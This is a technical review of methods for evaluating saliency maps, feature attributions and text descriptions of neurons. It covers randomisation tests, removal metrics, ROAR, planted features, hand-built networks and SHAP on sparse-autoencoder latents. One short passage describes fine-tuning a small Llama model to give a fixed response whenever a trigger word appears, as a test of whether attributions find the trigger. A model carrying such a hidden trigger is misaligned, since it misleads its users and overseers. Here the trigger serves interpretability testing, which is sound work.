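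Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation does badly on tests that randomise the model's weights, as do several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. But on tests that blur the regions an attribution map ranks highest, these methods are substantially better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients at finding regions that matter to the classifier.

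One cause is the way SSIM treats noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their means by a second factor:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where c is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, which makes this second factor, and so the whole score, very small. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise statistically, so their low similarity after randomisation may come partly from noise and only partly from sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the two.

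Another problem with randomising from the output down is that it leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether trained or random. A correct map should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation, which limits how much the map should change. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal, because they carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the model's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

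Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and every strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. With weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and given that the strong inputs push the neuron upwards, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much. This follows from a theorem Binder and colleagues prove for a single neuron, and their experiments suggest that whole networks behave similarly.

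The result also depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the signs are kept. A newer example comes from *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomisation, the most important tenth of the patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9%, against 10% expected by chance. The maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, which on its own looks like a clear failure. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

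### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first tested whether the order in which layers are randomised matters. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as they randomised one layer at either end. But the saliency maps changed faster when randomisation started from the input. Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had seemed almost insensitive to randomisation from the output down, responded much more in this order. The gaps between methods also shrank, although their ranking changed only slightly.

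The first repair, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by adding small random changes to N copies of the image, computing a map for each, and averaging the maps before measuring similarity. N = 50 was enough for stable results. The gradient and SmoothGrad did markedly worse under Smooth MPRT, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounted for some of the gradient methods' advantage, but most of the gap between methods remained.

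The second repair, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where e is the original map and ê is the map for the random network. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. The method needs only two maps per image and avoids the question of layer order.

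This version changed the ranking of methods considerably. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result, and no method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included a map of random numbers as a control. It correctly ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings it still ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. When a metric ranks random numbers above a real method, either the result is a false positive or the method is very bad, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

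Entropy also doesn't reflect changes in where the scores fall, because it is computed from a histogram, which records how often each value occurs but not where. If a map's high scores all moved from the dog to the background, its entropy would stay the same.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and no version scored above 0.74. One of the repaired versions scored higher than the original in every setting, though often by less than the variation between runs.

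### A limit on complete and linear methods

A method can respond to the weights and still fail to answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its average output on a baseline distribution μ:

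$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, the method gives each feature the same score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem concerns questions about what happens when one feature changes by up to δ. For example, would a slightly higher income raise this applicant's chance of a loan? Does a watermark affect the diagnosis from this X-ray? The user must choose between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", using only the attribution.

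The proof needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary beyond the range in question, and the baseline must put some probability there. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, every decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

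Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the worst-case model. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

Suppose two credit models use income as their only feature, and both output 0.6 at the applicant's income and 0.5 at the baseline income. Completeness requires that income get a score of +0.1 in both, even if one model's output is rising at the applicant's income and the other's is falling. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the applicant can get different scores because they differ at the baseline. An attribution may therefore change under randomisation, and pass the test, without tracking the model's behaviour near the input.

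Attribution methods might do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, and an attribution map may be more informative about whole regions.

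The theorem leaves several options open. Complete and linear methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and knowledge about how a network was trained may rule out the troublesome cases. The gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough. A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and only changes of at least ε matter. Then n random queries within the range δ can achieve a specificity of 1 and

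$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. When ten features change together, reaching more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries.

### What a pass or a fail supports

Passing supports the claim that a method's maps vary with the weights, on the networks and images tested, but doesn't show that the maps are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. A larger change in the maps also doesn't mean the method is better. Binder and colleagues would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods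 that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of those methods, including Guided Backpropagation, pass by this yes-or-no standard.

A failure supports only the claim that, for the tested combination of method, network and task, the map can't serve as evidence of what the network learned in training. For example, a doctor who saw the Guided Backpropagation map of the child's X-ray could not have told whether the network had learned anything about bones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) warns against concluding that the method is insensitive to weights in general, because the network's architecture may be enough to produce a plausible map on that task.

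*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from its own method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomised. The maps evidently reveal almost nothing about what those three layers learned. But the convolutional layers below were still trained, and the maps could depend heavily on them. Randomising from the input up would test this, as would a task with two objects where only one determines the label.

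## Scoring feature attributions by removal and by known answers

A saliency map can pass a randomisation test and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers check whether it highlights the right ones by removing the features it ranks highest and recording how the output changes, or by building data or networks where they already know which features matter.

### Deletion, insertion and their counterparts for text

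Removing features in order of importance and recording the classifier's score, as the usual metric for saliency maps does, gives a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking makes it rise early. Researchers summarise either curve by the area under it, or summarise deletion by the average drop over L steps:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

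Here f(x) is the score on the full input and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals. For text, it is common to select a set of words r, called a rationale, and compute two differences:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where x∖r is the text without the rationale and f(r) is the score on the rationale alone. High comprehensiveness means the classifier needs those words. Sufficiency close to zero means they are enough.

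Suppose a classifier gives "a truly wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks the words in the order "wonderful", "truly", "film", "a".

| Words removed or added | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The average drop is (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.40)/5 = 0.30. Removing the words in the opposite order gives drops of 0, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, for an average of 0.10. If the rationale is "truly wonderful", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02.

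These scores can be wrong when features are redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that computes OR. If either of two words is enough for a positive label and both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the metric scores whichever word is removed first as useless.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the ROAR test

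More generally, removing part of an input can produce something the classifier has probably never seen, such as the phrase "a truly film" or a photograph with grey holes in it. The classifier's score may drop because the input looks strange, whether or not the removed part mattered.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information remained in the other 10% of the pixels, so most of the original drop came from the images looking unfamiliar to the classifier.

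Their remedy, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further datasets with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train five new networks from random starts on each altered dataset and average their test accuracy. A larger drop means a better ranking.
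4. Compare the result with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

The accuracies on ImageNet with 90% of pixels replaced were as follows.

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.1% |
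| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.4% |

The three standard methods did worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients on noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The standard methods scored poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed values, which put strongly negative pixels at the bottom. When they squared the values first, so that only size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore applies only to signed rankings.

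### What retraining costs

ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network after removing features, so it no longer tests the network that the map was meant to explain. Zhou and colleagues describe a network that relies only on feature x₁, in data where x₂ would serve equally well. A map that highlights x₁ is correct, but a network retrained without x₁ will use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy, so the map will score poorly under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide an important feature. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, and that testing several removal levels should show when the last redundant copy has been removed.

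Their own validation on artificial data shows how far the two questions can diverge. Each example had 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether z is positive, and only the four features with nonzero a carry information about it. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were removed. They took this as a success for ROAR, which it is if the aim is to find where the information lies. However, the noise η affects all 16 features, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model may therefore have depended on them heavily, and if it did, the early drop in accuracy partly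 reflected that dependence.

Retraining also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to its own attribution method on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, and caught up once its own maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so this bias may explain some of the large gap in the table.

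The shape of the removed region can also reveal what the image showed. If exactly the pixels of a bird are removed, they leave a bird-shaped hole. A metric called ROAD (for "remove and debias") makes the outline harder to see by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. ROAD needs no retraining, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that it has the blurriness bias as well.

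ROAR's last drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. ROAR scores each attribution method as a whole, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the map for one X-ray is right.

### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether removal metrics rank attribution methods consistently. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the size of the gradient, Gradient × Input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (which, like LRP, passes relevance back through the layers). An edge detector served as a baseline. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

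$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings look random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha for any version of the metrics was 0.48, for the average drop over 100 pixels replaced with the dataset's average colour. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Without it, alpha was 0.37, and with random colours as the replacement it was 0.13. A ranking of methods averaged over thousands of images is therefore little help in predicting which method will give the best map for the next image.

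Tomsett and colleagues also tried removing the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map should produce only a small drop. This reversed the ranking of the methods and gave the edge detector the best score, a clear false positive of the metric. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over a patch of sky with the average colour removes little that a classifier needs.

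A third metric in the study measured the correlation between pixels' relevance and the change in output when each pixel was changed on its own. Across images, this metric's scores had a correlation of between 0.00 and 0.34 with the ordinary average drop, depending on the attribution method. The study covers one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

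Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found a similar conflict on ImageNet. For each of eight methods, insertion and deletion scores correlated at −0.64 to −0.72 across images, with both metrics oriented so that higher is better. They conclude that the two metrics reflect opposite notions of a good explanation. But the images may also contribute to the negative correlation. If a classifier stays confident about an image whatever is missing, both curves will be high, which gives a good insertion score and a bad deletion score.

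The coarseness of a map also affects these scores. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the eight (0.059, where lower is better) but one of the worst insertion scores (0.500, where higher is better). Blurring its maps, with the network unchanged, improved insertion to 0.55 and worsened deletion to 0.134. Details of the procedure mattered less in this study than in Tomsett's. Changing the replacement value, or removing patches instead of single pixels, gave scores that correlated at 0.78 or higher with the originals.

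*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* avoids removal by using mosaics. Each mosaic combines four pictures, two from a target class and two from other classes. Positive relevance on a target picture counts as a true positive (tp) and positive relevance elsewhere as a false positive (fp). Negative relevance gives true and false negatives in the same way. The main scores include

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

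For precision on ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all of ImageNet. On VGG-11, a smaller network, alpha never reached 0.6. These values are mostly higher than Tomsett's, but alpha also depends on which methods are ranked, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Different scores computed from the same mosaics usually ranked the methods differently. For example, B-cos, a network design with built-in explanations, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because it assigns hardly any negative relevance. The scores are also easy to inflate. A map that puts all its relevance on a single pixel of a target picture gets perfect precision even though it explains almost nothing.

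### Planting a feature that the network must use

Mosaics assume that the evidence for "cat" lies in the pictures of cats. Zhou and colleagues avoided this assumption by changing the labels. In a set of bird photographs, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the label. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. A network that gets 95% right on a large test set in that case must be using the watermark.

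Earlier benchmarks lacked this guarantee. Yang (2019) reported in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that some attribution methods are more prone to false positives than others. But Zhou and colleagues argue that a network could reach full accuracy on the benchmark's data without using the object it counts as important.

The score is the share of total attribution that falls in the region F where the alteration can appear:

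$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. F has to cover every place where any alteration might appear, because a network can also use absence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, "nothing at the top" is a perfectly good reason to answer "negative".

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species, with five kinds of alteration (watermark, blur, brightness, hue and noise). In the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have been inside the altered region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. Maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence.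 A doctor using them to look for a hospital stamp on X-rays might find it in the maps for images the network classified as cancer, but not in the others.

A correct attribution can still score below 100%, though. A network may notice that a region has a different hue by comparing it with the rest of the picture, and some attribution outside the region would then be legitimate. This is a weaker justification for attribution outside a watermark.

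The same approach works on text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Some researchers treat attention weights as attributions. These weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a sentence. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention.

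Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify using only those, found the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label. Some models then selected those useless articles and missed useful ones.

### Networks built by hand

With planted features, the researcher knows where the attribution should fall but not how large each score should be. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network does one simple kind of reasoning. In the "conflict" test, one feature cancels another's effect. In the "interaction" test, one feature determines another's weight. In the "meaningful zero" test, a value of zero is informative, like a heart rate of zero. The table shows the mean squared error of each method's attributions. Errors can be compared within a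 column but not between columns.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
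| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP are two ways of approximating SHAP values.

Every method in the table handles a weighted sum, but none gets the conflict right. In the hand-built network, the cancelling feature switches off a ReLU unit, so the gradient is zero and both conflicting features get a score of zero. Shapley sampling does better because it tries many combinations of features. Gradient × Input fails on the meaningful zero because multiplying the gradient by an input of zero always gives a score of zero.

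The "known" answers depend on how they are computed. Lee and colleagues set inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and recorded the effect. A method that divides credit between interacting features differently can therefore show an error even if it describes the network correctly. The results also do not always carry over to trained networks. The error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060 on a trained network with the same conflict, perhaps because the conflict was spread over many neurons.

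The clearest success of these tests was finding a bug in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library. In a network where some inputs could not affect the predicted class, DeepLIFT should have given those inputs no credit, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Applying the step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended reduced the error to zero.

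Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one token at a time put all the attribution on the trigger (a score of 1.000), while Shapley sampling scored 0.669 and Integrated Gradients only 0.040. In a less reliable version, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.078. A low score can come from a network that has not fully learned the planted rule, which is why Zhou and colleagues required high accuracy before judging a map.

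### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder latents

The same methods can attribute an output to internal features instead of pixels or words. Researchers can then change a feature directly and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran this test on the latents of an SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using sentences from film reviews.

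They trained a linear probe to predict sentiment from the SAE's 32,768 latents and used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the latents. They then selected the 116 latents that had a nonzero probe weight and were active in at least 5% of sentences. They steered each of these latents by raising its activation at the last token, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The importance correlation compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the effects, and the directional correlation also takes the signs into account.

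| Ranking | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |

Asterisks mark results that were still significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. SHAP had some success predicting which latents mattered, but none predicting which way they would push the output. The raw probe weights had some success with direction but none with which latents mattered. SHAP's figures were similar when the probe was a small neural network (0.279 and −0.157).

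Part of SHAP's failure on direction follows from its formula. For a linear probe, the SHAP value of latent j on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average over a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences:

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j^{\text{evaluation}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{background}}\big)$$

Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is largely random. We can therefore learn little about the latent from the sign of the average. SHAP values for single sentences don't have this problem. In a separate ablation test restricted to active latents, their directional correlation was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values.

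The study also applies SHAP and steering to different systems. SHAP explains the probe, while steering changes GPT-2, which may not use the latents as the probe does. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. The study is a fair test of whether SHAP is useful for choosing latents to steer, but it is weaker evidence about whether SHAP describes the probe correctly.

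Agreement between methods did not show that they were accurate. With the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient × Input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects of steering. The significant results are also fragile, because no correlation was significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 latents each.

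A final experiment used sentences with a known change. When the researchers added a clause that expressed sentiment, SHAP identified the latents that had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it scored 0.520, barely better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues had found much the same weakness with absent features in their watermark experiments.

### Matching the score to the claim

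*Unifying VXAI* sorts the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups and finds no consensus on which to use. Because the metrics measure different things, it makes sense to choose one based on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| This network's output depends on these features | Deletion or comprehensiveness, without retraining | A random ranking, an edge detector and at least two replacement values |
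| These features are enough for the output | Insertion or sufficiency | Random selections of the same size |
| The label is hard to predict without these features | ROAR | A random ranking and blurred copies of the maps |
| The method would reveal a shortcut | A planted feature | The region's share of the image, and results for images without the feature |
| The software computes what it should | A hand-built network | The baseline that defines the right answer |
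| Changing this latent will push the output up or down | Steering or ablation | Separate results for size and direction |

Averaging several scores is risky because insertion and deletion can disagree for reasons unrelated to the network. It is better to report each score and explain any conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that studies should also state the assumptions behind the attribution, such as the baseline, because a different baseline can change the map.

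Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to look for shortcuts in a real network. The developer first trains another network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, such as a watermark, and checks whether the method highlights that feature. If it doesn't, a map that shows no shortcuts in the real network is no reassurance that there are none.

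## Testing text descriptions of neurons and features

A feature attribution explains one output at a time, whereas a text description of a unit, such as "active on days of the week", predicts when the unit will activate across every text the network could read. The unit may be a neuron, an SAE latent or any other direction in activation space. A description can wrongly include inputs that don't activate the unit or leave out inputs that do, and many common scores detect only one of these errors.

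### How a unit gets a description and a score

A person or a language model usually describes a unit by reading the excerpts from a large collection of text that activate it most and noting what they have in common. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated this in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 descriptions reached a simulation score of at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

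Simulation needs a predicted activation for every token. EleutherAI, a research group, proposed a score called detection that takes less compute, in which a language model reads whole passages and picks out those that fit the description. In a third score, fuzzing, the language model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Researchers can also skip the language model and compare activations with concept labels, such as a list of the images that contain a dog.

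Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 earlier studies have the same basic structure. Each uses a metric s(a, c) to compare a list a of the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a list c of how well the description applies to each input. The studies differ in the metric, the inputs, the source of c, and whether they score tokens, pixels or whole inputs.

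### Patterns in the top examples

The top examples can suggest a convincing description that fails on other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, question-answering passages from Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's final layer produced a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and the researchers treated each coordinate of the vector as a neuron.

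Annotators then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a coordinate, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
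| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences suggests that the patterns annotators found in the top sentences were mostly real. But the top sentences for a random direction resemble one another just as much, so a pattern in them is no evidence that a coordinate is more meaningful in the network than any other direction. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 61–91% for coordinates and 66–91% for random directions, so the results don't rule out a moderate difference.

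The patterns also differed between text collections. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering passages began with the dates of events, and those from the novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic, even though that topic may not become more common along the direction as a whole. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the extreme changes with the collection.

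For 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, however, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the activation in all four collections. Chance would produce this in 1.7% of pairs in a single collection, but almost never in all four. Coordinate 221 may also be polysemantic, with all three descriptions true but each too narrow. Top examples are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but testing a hypothesis requires other text, weaker activations and inputs that leave the unit inactive.

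### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 100 images in a collection of 100,000, and all 100 show dogs. No other image shows a dog, but 900 show other animals. Ten of the dogs are poodles. Recall is the share of the active images that a description covers, and precision is the share of the covered images on which the neuron is active. F1 combines them:

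$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Description | Images covered | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Animal | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.991 |
| Poodle | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.999 |

Recall is the same for "dog" and "animal", and precision is the same for "dog" and "poodle". Accuracy is almost the same for all three, because nearly all the images show no animal and leave the neuron inactive.

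The choice of test examples can cause the same problem. OpenAI's simulation score used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. In the image example, five random images would include an animal other than a dog only about 4% of the time, so "animal" would nearly always score as well as "dog".

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's neuron descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of the described concept. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

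Pairing the descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the descriptions were not arbitrary. But their F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with their original scores. The weak correlation is partly expected, because every description in the sample had originally scored between 0.8 and 1.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons as described. For example, to test a neuron described as responding to years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt containing another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output. Other neurons may carry the same information, so a failed swap doesn't prove that a neuron is irrelevant. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural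 Networks*, point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because words describe it well.

### Two sanity checks for the metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the dog example into a test of the metrics themselves. They start with a neuron and the concept labels that fit it best, then damage the labels in one of two ways:

- The **missing labels test** deletes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow.
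- The **extra labels test** adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad.

Either change should lower the score. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings in vision and language.

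| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, intersection over union (IoU) |
| Fail on missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Fail on extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
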